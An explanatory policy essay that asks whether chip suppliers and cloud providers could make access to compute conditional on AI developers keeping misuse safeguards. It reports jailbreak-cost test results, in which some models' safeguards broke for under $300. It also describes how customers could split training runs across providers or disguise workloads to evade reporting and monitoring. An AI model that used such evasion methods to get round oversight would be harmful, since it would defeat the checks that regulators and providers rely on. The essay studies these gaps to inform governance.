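# Can control of chips and cloud capacity enforce minimum safeguards against AI misuse?

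## What does it mean to make safeguards a condition of compute?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly in large data centres that belong to a few firms. A safeguard condition is a rule that limits a supplier to providing compute only to developers, or firms hosting their models, that maintain specified protections against misuse. The supplier might be a chip company or a data-centre owner, and the rule might come from its own terms of business or from a government. Other industries already work this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks verify customers and act against illicit payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for firms that provide compute, as intermediaries between governments and AI developers.

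The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because these need so much hardware that few firms can build them. Its main weakness is that a finished model is a file that is easy to copy.

### From a chip order to a user's request

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer's software passes huge amounts of text and other data through the chips and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running it to produce output is called inference.

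A frontier training run uses thousands or tens of thousands of chips. A single running copy of the finished model needs perhaps a few dozen, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). But popular services run many copies, and the paper estimated that inference already took up most AI compute.

Suppose a developer wants to build a frontier model and sell access to it. Somebody could refuse supply at each of these stages:

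1. A chip designer such as Nvidia orders chips from a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Each of these companies could decline the business, and governments could forbid it. Refusal this early is blunt, since nobody yet knows which model the chips will run.
2. A data-centre owner buys the finished chips. The seller can turn the buyer down, or an export authority can withhold a licence.
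3. The developer rents the chips for training. In raw capacity rental the customer runs its own software on the provider's machines, and the provider can decline the contract or cut it off halfway through. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside landlord to refuse it.
4. Training ends, and the developer needs chips again to serve the model. A provider can decline to host it. If the weights have leaked, or the developer has published them, other people can run the model on other hardware.
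5. A user sends a request. In a hosted-model service the provider itself runs the model and answers, so it can close the user's account or block a single answer.

More than one firm can block a model's output at the last stage. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on inference, reports that Anthropic's own classifiers (programs that screen text for harmful content) can stop its models' output. When Google hosts Anthropic's models on its Vertex AI platform, Google adds its own filter for images of child abuse.

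A safeguard condition affects that last stage from an earlier one. The chip seller or data-centre owner, who never sees the dangerous requests, withholds hardware from developers that fail to screen for them.

### What the safeguards are for

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using a model for serious harm. In biology, the worry is a user with some laboratory training who wants help making a pathogen more dangerous. The safeguard should block that help but still let a medical student ask how vaccines work. Sastry and colleagues point out that a design for a new pathogen could spread widely after one successful request, so the harm need not depend on how much compute was used.

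In the cyber case, someone wants a model to find a way into a hospital's network and write software that spreads through it. Misuse is harder to distinguish from legitimate use here because the hospital's own security staff may ask nearly the same questions to fix the vulnerability, so who is asking can matter as much as the wording.

The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes several kinds of safeguard. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, for instance by showing it examples of refusals, though the Forum calls the reliability of such methods an open question. They can run classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. They can also control who gets access and to which functions.

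Some of these measures are built into the model and others into the service around it, which affects what a condition on compute could secure. Refusal training changes the weights, so every copy of the model includes it, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such safeguards are much easier to remove once the weights are open. Classifiers and account checks are part of the service, so someone who copies only the weights does not get them.

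### Why the weakest developer sets the level

Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models. Alder and Birch guard against misuse carefully enough that getting dangerous help from either model takes about $20,000 of skilled effort. Cedar has done little to prevent misuse, so a malicious user who can choose among the three will use its model and spend only $50.

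If Alder doubles its efforts, breaking its safeguards costs $40,000, but the user can still go to Cedar and pay $50. If Cedar instead copies what Birch already does, the lowest price rises to $20,000. The public's protection depends on the weakest of the three firms' safeguards. The average cost of breaking them, which started at about $13,350, is irrelevant to a user who can choose any of the firms.

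Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, and they drew the same conclusion about attackers shopping around. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement from FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the tests, testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no method below an estimated $14,000 that worked across a whole field of harmful requests.

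Judging protection only by the weakest safeguards is a simplification. If Cedar's model were much less capable than the others, a user who switched to it would lose some capability. Many would-be criminals also use whatever is already on their phone, so Alder's safeguards stop some people regardless of what Cedar does. The weakest safeguards matter most with patient, competent attackers, who are the people biological and cyber safeguards most need to stop.

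It also explains why the small number of frontier developers both helps and hinders a common minimum standard. Holding a handful of developers to one is at least conceivable, as it would not be with hundreds, but a single hold-out removes most of the protection. Cedar may even profit from holding out, because it saves the cost of screening and gains legitimate customers who are tired of wrongful refusals.

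Voluntary promises have not closed the gap so far. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, a practice that began voluntarily in September 2023. The list includes xAI and Google DeepMind, which make Grok and Gemini, the two models that broke cheaply in FAR.AI's tests. One organisation's tests don't settle how safe a model is, but these do show that a published policy doesn't guarantee effective minimum safeguards.

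*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that central hosting lets a developer monitor use and cut people off, but that as capabilities spread, restricting individual deployments does little to prevent misuse across the whole system. This is a reason to set a minimum that binds everyone, but it also means that a minimum that misses even one capable model may achieve very little.

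### Why compute looked like the lever

A legislature could order Cedar to improve its safeguards, but enforcing the order would require a way to detect violations and a penalty that Cedar couldn't ignore, even if it operated from another country. Control of compute seemed to offer both.

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, published the standard form of the argument in February 2024. They credit T. Hwang, writing in 2018, as one of the first to see the importance of compute. They wanted to intervene during development because nobody can reliably find every copy of a model once copies circulate. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but they argued that compute combines four properties that the other inputs lack.

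Compute is detectable because large AI machines need big buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The paper's example, an Amazon machine of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts. Satellite images can reveal such sites but, according to the paper, finding a data centre does not show which models are in it.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. While one customer is using a chip's computing power, nobody else can use that power. By contrast, once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The paper gives the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

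Compute can also be measured. If those 20,000 chips each performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer got useful work out of 40 per cent of that capacity, which is a realistic figure, the training run would use about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates can still work out the upper limit.

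The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. ASML was the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main type of AI chip. These figures date from when the argument was developed and may not describe the present. When the paper appeared, no publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations in training.

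All four properties belong to the hardware. A government or supplier can use them to find out who has how much compute and to take it away, but not to tell whether the resulting model will help someone develop a pathogen. Two training runs of the same size on the same chips can produce one model with strong safeguards and another with none.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would halt training runs above a set size, and seeks control at chip fabrication, hardware distribution and user access. To enforce such a ceiling, an inspector mainly has to count operations. A safeguard condition would allow the large run but require the inspector to check the model and the service around it, which is harder. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference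 and measure the compute each used. Providers could not then check more detailed facts, such as whether a developer had run a particular safety evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

### The four links

For a safeguard condition to change what Cedar does, four things have to be true together:

- Somebody can refuse. A firm or government outside Cedar must control compute that Cedar needs, and must be able to withhold it.
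- That party can tell whether the safeguard exists. A promise in a contract is weak evidence, and a safeguard that worked on the day of an inspection may be switched off the following week.
- It is willing to refuse, or the law obliges it to. Cedar may be one of its largest customers, or a company in which it has invested.
- Cedar has no good substitute. If a rival provider, a foreign chip or a stock of older hardware will do the job, refusal costs Cedar some money and delay, and the unprotected model reaches the public anyway.

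Each link needs its own test, because a strong link can't make up for a broken one. A strict law does little if the provider can't tell a working classifier from a disconnected one, and even perfect inspection achieves nothing if Cedar can move its work elsewhere. Suppose each of the four links held 80% of the time, independently of the others. All four would hold together only about 40% of the time.

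The answers can also change over a model's life. If a provider refuses Cedar before training, Cedar has no model and must find thousands of chips elsewhere to train one. Once Cedar has the weights, it can respond to a refusal by running a copy on a few dozen chips elsewhere.

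## Who is in a position to refuse compute, and would they?

Companies that own data centres can switch off chips that are already running, while everyone further up the supply chain can only withhold new ones. The further up a supplier is, the longer its refusal takes to have an effect and the harder it is to target one careless developer.

### From the lithography machine to the server room

ASML sells the machines that print circuits onto silicon, so it could refuse to supply TSMC or another foundry. New machines take months to install and a new factory takes years to build, so chips would run short only long after the refusal. Machines already installed would keep printing, but they need ASML's engineers and spare parts, so withholding those would reduce chip production sooner. Either way, ASML can't cut off Cedar, the careless developer in the earlier example, without affecting others,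 because TSMC uses the same machines to make chips for phone companies and Cedar's rivals.

TSMC can target a refusal a little more precisely, since it knows whose design it is making. If it stopped making Google's TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself, the supply of new ones would end within months. But Nvidia sells to nearly everyone, so TSMC could cut off Cedar only by making Nvidia promise not to sell to it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are in much the same position. They make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip, and they sell it to chip designers. If they refused, production of new AI chips would stop once the designers had used up their stock of memory.

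Nvidia is the first company in the chain that could refuse to sell to Cedar by name. But according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who has how much compute, Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so the name on the invoice may not be Cedar's. A refused buyer would feel the loss fairly soon, because delivered hardware can be put to use quickly. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, took about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

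Losing only new chips would quickly leave a fast-growing developer short of the compute it had planned on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in each of 2024 and 2025. If a developer growing at that rate stopped receiving chips today, it would have half its planned compute after six months and a quarter after a year. It could still serve its current models on the chips it already had.

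The data-centre owner can revoke a customer's access in minutes if the contract allows it, which stops both training and inference. Smaller clouds have the same power over their own machines, but they don't always deal with the final user. For example, Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller clouds, and Epoch AI reports that it then rents this capacity out to its own customers.

### Five companies own most of the chips

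The industry calls the largest data-centre owners hyperscalers. Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch has to infer these figures. It first estimates how many chips each designer sold, mostly from revenue and typical prices. It then divides them among buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending, and labels the rest "Other". To add up different kinds of chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

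Epoch's method has gaps. Evidence on Oracle is thin, with only one analyst estimate of its 2024 purchases. Epoch doesn't count smuggled chips or the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and it may credit a company with hardware that outside investors partly own. Epoch AI's newsletter put the five companies' share lower, at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but both versions show the same modest rise, and none of the known gaps looks big enough to bring the 71% figure below half.

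There is no good figure for 2026 yet. Epoch left out the first quarter because the data weren't final. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, which suggests that the concentration may have stopped rising. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67% of cloud infrastructure spending in the second quarter of 2026, but that spending includes ordinary business computing as well as AI.

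The five hyperscalers' 71% share leaves a lot of computing power in other hands. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the other 29% comes to about 5.8 million, more than three times what OpenAI was using. Chinese companies own only a little over 5% of the total, so most of that remainder is held by others. A developer that all five hyperscalers refused would find these chips already in use, and not connected in one place as a big training run requires. But it would need far fewer of them to serve a finished model.

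### Who rents and who owns

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. The other three large American developers belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips. The table gives the Chip Users explorer's median estimates for the end of 2025, with 90% ranges.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
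| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Mainly Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta, which also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX |

Going by the medians, the two developers that rent their compute used about 48% of the five developers' total, so outside providers could cut off roughly half of it.

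Some of these cloud providers host much of one AI developer's computing capacity at a single site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. That is about two-fifths of the computing capacity Anthropic was using. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its other sites might not be able to cover the loss of a large one.

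The split between developers that rent compute and those that own it is a problem for the whole proposal. In FAR.AI's tests, the two models that broke cheaply came from Google and SpaceXAI, which both get compute from within their own corporate groups. The two that held up far better came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent theirs. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results suggest that compute owners have the most power over the developers that least need outside pressure.

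### What a refusal would cost the landlord

Of the big suppliers, Oracle comes closest to being independent of the AI labs, because it trains no frontier model of its own. OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, according to UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded*. But Oracle's AI compute business depends mostly on OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally of signed compute contracts by the newsletter AIStockWire, puts Oracle's share at about $300 billion, all of it from OpenAI. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the AI labs' largest commitments to Oracle amount to 9.9 times its annual revenue. For Nscale, a small British cloud company, the multiple is 3,133. It is hard to imagine either company cutting off such a large customer because its classifier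 for detecting misuse was weak.

Smaller cloud companies can have equally close financial ties to their customers. IREN, which rents chips to a frontier lab it doesn't name, told investors about a new five-year contract in which the customer prepays roughly 90% of the chips' cost (NewsBreak, *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*).

Amazon both sells computing to Anthropic and invests in it, so it would lose revenue and damage its own investment if it cut Anthropic off. Amazon had invested $8 billion before April 2026, then added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to its filing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Microsoft has a smaller version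 of the same arrangement, with up to $5 billion invested in Anthropic and $30 billion of cloud purchases by Anthropic, and Nvidia committed up to $10 billion in the same round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

An investor could in theory use its stake to press for better safeguards, and it would have something to lose if someone used Claude to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An investor that refused to supply compute would also give up monthly rent to help prevent a catastrophe that may never happen.

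SpaceX is a more unusual supplier because it competes with its customer, Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for compute through 2029. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that either side can leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, whereas Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) points out that SpaceX could leave before most of Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives.

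SpaceX has an unusually clear legal power to refuse, but it also has a lot of money at stake. One customer, reportedly Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The bigger problem is that nobody could trust SpaceX's reasons for refusing. Elon Musk, who runs the company, called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026. By May he had rented Anthropic a data centre and was praising its leadership, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. If he evicted Anthropic on safety grounds, he would also be weakening a competitor of his own model, Grok.

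Google DeepMind gets its compute from its parent company, Google, so Google would have to refuse its own lab. A parent company can overrule its lab, and perhaps sometimes it will, but that is ordinary management. The parent's ownership of the chips gives outsiders no extra check on the lab.

Anthropic is moving somewhat in the same direction. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, it leases chips itself and pays partners to house and power them, partly to reduce its dependence on suppliers that compete with it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. One five-year deal involves $125.2 billion in lease payments. In another deal, worth $63 billion, banks and an investment firm are financing a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, according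 to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. A finance company like this has little reason to care about anything except whether its customer pays.

Cutting off a customer might cost a provider less than this suggests, because compute is scarce and the provider can rent the capacity to someone else. Epoch reported in May that the price of renting chips had risen about 30% in 2026, and IREN told investors that it had re-let some H100s at double the original price. Infobae reported that Musk has said SpaceX would be willing to take its capacity back from Anthropic. I find the scarcity argument convincing for a few thousand chips but much less so for a whole campus, because OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 89% of the contract value in AIStockWire's tally, and the obvious replacement for either one is the other.

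### When providers have cut customers off

No cloud provider is publicly known to have dropped a frontier developer over weak misuse safeguards. Providers have dropped other customers over their conduct, and two cases show what led them to do so.

In January 2021 Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, days after the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon said that over the preceding weeks it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence, and that Parler had no effective process for dealing with them. This complaint is close to a safeguard condition, because Amazon objected to Parler's moderation as well as to the posts. Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler stayed offline for about a month until it found another host. Amazon had known about the posts for weeks, but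 it acted after the riot, when Google and Apple were already removing Parler from their app stores.

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. In response, Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. In September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry but kept the rest of the relationship. By then, the Guardian reported, Unit 8200 had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre and was planning to put it on Amazon's cloud.

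So providers can act quickly, and a contract doesn't necessarily stop them. But in both cases the pressure came from outside after the harm was public, and neither customer mattered much to the provider's revenue, whereas OpenAI matters enormously to Oracle's. A safeguard condition would also have to work before anyone had been hurt, when there is no riot or newspaper investigation to pressure the provider to act.

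### Would a legal duty settle it?

A law could remove much of the commercial disincentive to refuse compute. A provider that refuses Cedar voluntarily loses the business to a competitor, but a law that binds every provider would require the competitor to refuse too. Fines for failing to refuse can also exceed the rent a provider would lose by refusing. A law would also give a provider with a ten-year contract firmer grounds for suspending it, and a regulator's finding against Anthropic would be easier to believe than one from Musk.

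A duty to refuse compute would leave some of the conflict of interest in place. Oracle has $300 billion at stake, so if it must act only when it knows that a tenant's safeguards are weak, it has a strong reason not to find out. Someone without that stake would have to do the checking. For Google, a duty to refuse compute to Google DeepMind would be no different from a duty on the developer. A government that wanted outside leverage over Google would have to go through its suppliers, TSMC or the memory makers, and could then stop only new TPUs.

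Governments might also hesitate to order a cutoff. Ordering Oracle to stop serving OpenAI would harm OpenAI's users, who number around a billion, as well as Oracle's shareholders and lenders. A developer that doubts such an order will come has less reason to improve its safeguards.

Withholding the next delivery of chips is a more believable threat. A developer growing at OpenAI's pace would lose half its planned compute within six months, and no one would lose service on the first day. But withholding chips does little about a dangerous model the developer has already finished.

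## What can a compute provider see of a customer's work?

A data-centre owner can cut off a customer in minutes but may know very little about what the customer was doing. How much it knows depends mostly on which service it was selling.

Suppose Cedar rents 5,000 chips from Amazon as raw capacity and uses them to serve its model. Amazon knows who signed the contract, how many chips Cedar uses and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much data goes in and out. It doesn't see Cedar's code or its users' prompts. If someone asks the model for help with a pathogen, the request crosses Amazon's network as encrypted traffic.

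Suppose instead that Amazon offers the same model through Bedrock, its hosted-model service. Amazon then handles each request and answer, so it can screen both, even if the chips and weights are identical to those in the rental case.

A host that handles all of a customer's requests may still choose not to keep or read them. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for the Azure OpenAI service, the company could store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and its staff could review those its systems flagged. Some customers could apply to switch off both the storage and the human review. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock from the same year, abuse detection was fully automated, no employee read prompts or answers, and Bedrock didn't store them. Both companies could still screen each request as it arrived, but investigating a suspicious pattern weeks later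 would be much harder without stored prompts.

OpenAI and Anthropic can see the requests that their own users send, but the companies that rent them raw capacity generally can't.

### Four roles for the landlord

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. They looked only at services that let customers run their own software and judged how much of each role providers could already perform.

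| Role | Task | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect buildings, hardware and networks | Enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but not well-resourced experts |
| Record keeping | Keep data on customers and their usage | Highly feasible, and providers already do much of it |
| Verifying | Confirm who the customer is | Likely feasible for large customers |
| Verifying | Tell large-scale training from inference | Likely feasible |
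| Verifying | Count the operations a job used | Feasible |
| Verifying | Check details of the code or data | Not possible without looking at them |
| Enforcing | Cut off an account | Highly feasible |
| Enforcing | Block one particular model | Not possible without looking at code or data |

The last two rows matter for a safeguard condition because Amazon could close Cedar's whole account but couldn't pick out one unsafe model and leave Cedar's other work running.

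The provider's records also differ in how easily a customer can falsify them. A customer can invent a billing address or hide behind a shell company, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks run on risky clients, including identifying who ultimately owns the firm. Chip-hours are very hard to fake because the provider assigns the chips and bills for them. A customer can alter its patterns of power use or network traffic, but probably only by wasting some of the computing power it has paid for.

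### Counting the operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has run. A cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, each running at 40% of its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days.

A 2023 US executive order, which the government rescinded in January 2025, used that total as its reporting threshold. Laws with such thresholds, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, still depend on the developer's own figures, according to the forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size*. A provider could check those figures independently, since its invoices already record the number of chips and the hours.

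A provider can't tell from its invoices what share of the capacity did useful work. If that share were 30% instead of 40%, the same run would take 77 days. The provider can estimate the share by measuring how busy the chips are, how much data passes through their memory, or how much power they draw, though power doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work done. These measurements give only an upper limit on the computation used for the training run, because some of the operations may have had nothing to do with it.

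The assumptions make a large difference. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. By the arithmetic above, that cluster would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁶.

Customer totals are most useful for spotting a newcomer and reveal very little about the largest developers. At 40% utilisation, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours. OpenAI's compute providers can be sure that it regularly passes that threshold, but they can't tell from the total whether the operations went into training one enormous model, running a thousand experiments or answering users' questions.

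### Dividing the job among three landlords

A customer can avoid a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations by dividing a job of about that size equally among three providers. Each provider then counts about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and has nothing to report. Banks use the term "structuring" for the same trick with cash, in which someone splits a large transaction into small ones to avoid a report to the authorities.

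The customer could use the providers one after another. It would train on 50,000 chips at the first for about 19 days, save the partly trained weights and continue at the next. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this the most straightforward and economical method, since the technical work hardly changes. However, each provider can see that the cluster is big enough to reach the threshold in 58 days. If the rule also covered the speed of computation, as Heim and colleagues recommend, the provider would have a reason to ask questions.

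Alternatively, the customer could use all three at once, with about 16,700 chips at each, and have the sites exchange updates as they train. No provider would then see a very large cluster. This is technically harder, and it is unclear how well it works at frontier scale. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used small models of up to a billion parameters on only four servers of eight chips each.

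In both cases, the providers can find the total by pooling their records. Three entries of 3.3 × 10²⁵ under one customer's name add up to about 10²⁶. The providers have to report jobs well below the threshold, down to a third of it to catch a three-way split and a tenth to catch a ten-way split. They also need to recognise the same customer under different names.

Rival companies will not want to show each other their customer lists, and competition law may forbid it. They could instead report only to the government. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) suggest another solution, private set intersection, which is a cryptographic method for comparing lists that reveals only the matches. For example, Amazon would learn that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere, without learning anything about Oracle's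 other customers.

Seferis and Fist conclude that providers could probably detect splitting, but they make several assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, though they say the exact number isn't important.
- Those providers record the necessary measurements and know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body, which in practice happens only in part.
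- The customer wants its model within about 18 months. Someone willing to wait three years or more could still get through, but by then other developers would have moved on.

The reporting assumption looks the weakest. If one of the three providers is abroad and stays out of the pool, the records of the other two add up to only 6.7 × 10²⁵, so the customer still appears to be below the threshold. The same happens if the customer does a third of the training on its own chips.

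Splitting a run across providers becomes less attractive as the run gets bigger, so it mainly helps developers only slightly over the threshold. To stay under 10²⁶ operations at each provider, a developer that needs 10²⁷ would have to find more than ten with enough spare capacity.

### Telling training from inference

To find out what OpenAI's 40 hours of computing were for, a provider would need to infer the type of job from hardware and billing data, a technique called workload classification. A conventional frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns with little outside traffic. A service with millions of users sends out answers all day, and its load rises and falls with demand.

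Heim and colleagues describe how a provider might use these differences. Cedar would declare what it planned to run, and a classifier trained on earlier jobs would compare the declaration with measurements from the cluster. If the result was inconclusive, someone would investigate. Six commercial providers told the researchers that they often already collected this kind of data to improve their service.

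The evidence in 2024 came mostly from research clusters. Classifiers reached 95% accuracy on one public collection of more than 3,000 jobs, but researchers had usually run the test jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud. Even with a 5% error rate, most alarms would be false if undeclared training runs were rare. If ten of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were undeclared training runs, and the classifier were wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs.

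Later work has improved on those results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 with an external probe. His classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. An outside inspector could use such a probe without trusting readings from the operator's own software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking a declared job against the current the chip draws.

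These methods are less reliable when customers try to disguise their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43–87% on the most difficult disguised jobs. Both experiments were also tiny by frontier standards, with one chip in Gargiulo's and at most eight in Rahman and Tajdari's. Scale probably helps the provider, since a customer can't easily hide that it has rented 50,000 connected chips, and any disguise that wastes a tenth of them is expensive. Heim and colleagues' verdict of "likely feasible" therefore still seems right for honest customers and for very large conventional training runs, but optimistic for a determined evader with a smaller job.

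The difference between training and inference may also be shrinking. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of building a frontier model, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, even though its purpose is training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become too similar for classification to separate them.

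A classifier could best help enforce a safeguard condition by detecting that Cedar has started serving a model on a large scale. The provider would then know when to ask Cedar for evidence of safeguards, which it can't get from power and network readings.

### A log that the developer keeps

An AI developer knows far more about its computing jobs than its compute provider does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all of their computing and let an outside auditor check the log. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, in which companies would move chips from improving models to other work, such as serving customers. It would also record some of the information required for a safeguard condition.

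Each entry records a job's chip-hours, the user or account responsible, and one of four job types: research and development, inference for outside users, inference for the company's own use, or monitoring. The company records the code and data for research jobs, and the model and amount of text for inference jobs. It also keeps inference transcripts unless the customer has an agreement that forbids storage. A monitoring entry identifies the jobs being monitored, so an auditor could see that Cedar's misuse classifier was running and which service it covered, but would still have to test whether the classifier caught anything.

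The company then sorts the entries into categories, using AI and human reviewers, and publishes each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers and 4% to safeguard classifiers. The company also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it has labelled as harmless to the slowdown, which makes it riskier to hide capability research under a harmless label.

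They concede that this basic version isn't robust enough, but argue that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even when companies had strong reasons to cheat. This estimate is for a proposed scheme and depends on the log covering all the compute a company uses, including any it obtains from outside. The scheme also needs an auditor who can check the entries and a workable distinction between research that improves capabilities and research that doesn't, which they admit is hard to draw. They list lying executives and conspiracies among staff as remaining risks.

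An error of 6% might be acceptable for verifying an industry-wide slowdown, but it is much less reassuring for finding a single unsafe model. If the figure means that 6% of a company's compute could go unaccounted for, that would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents at a company of OpenAI's size. At 40% utilisation, that much compute would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in four weeks.

Cloud providers could make the log harder to falsify, because the hours Cedar logs for rented chips have to match the hours on its invoices. If providers pooled their invoices, an auditor could also look for compute that Cedar rented elsewhere and left out of the log. An auditor could not check Google's log this way, because Google has no outside provider that invoices it for compute.

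### The privacy objection

Developers have good reasons to dislike being monitored by their compute providers. A detailed record of Anthropic's chip use might show Google or SpaceX, which both compete with it, when it was training models and at what scale. Governments could also misuse the records, especially when the customer is foreign.

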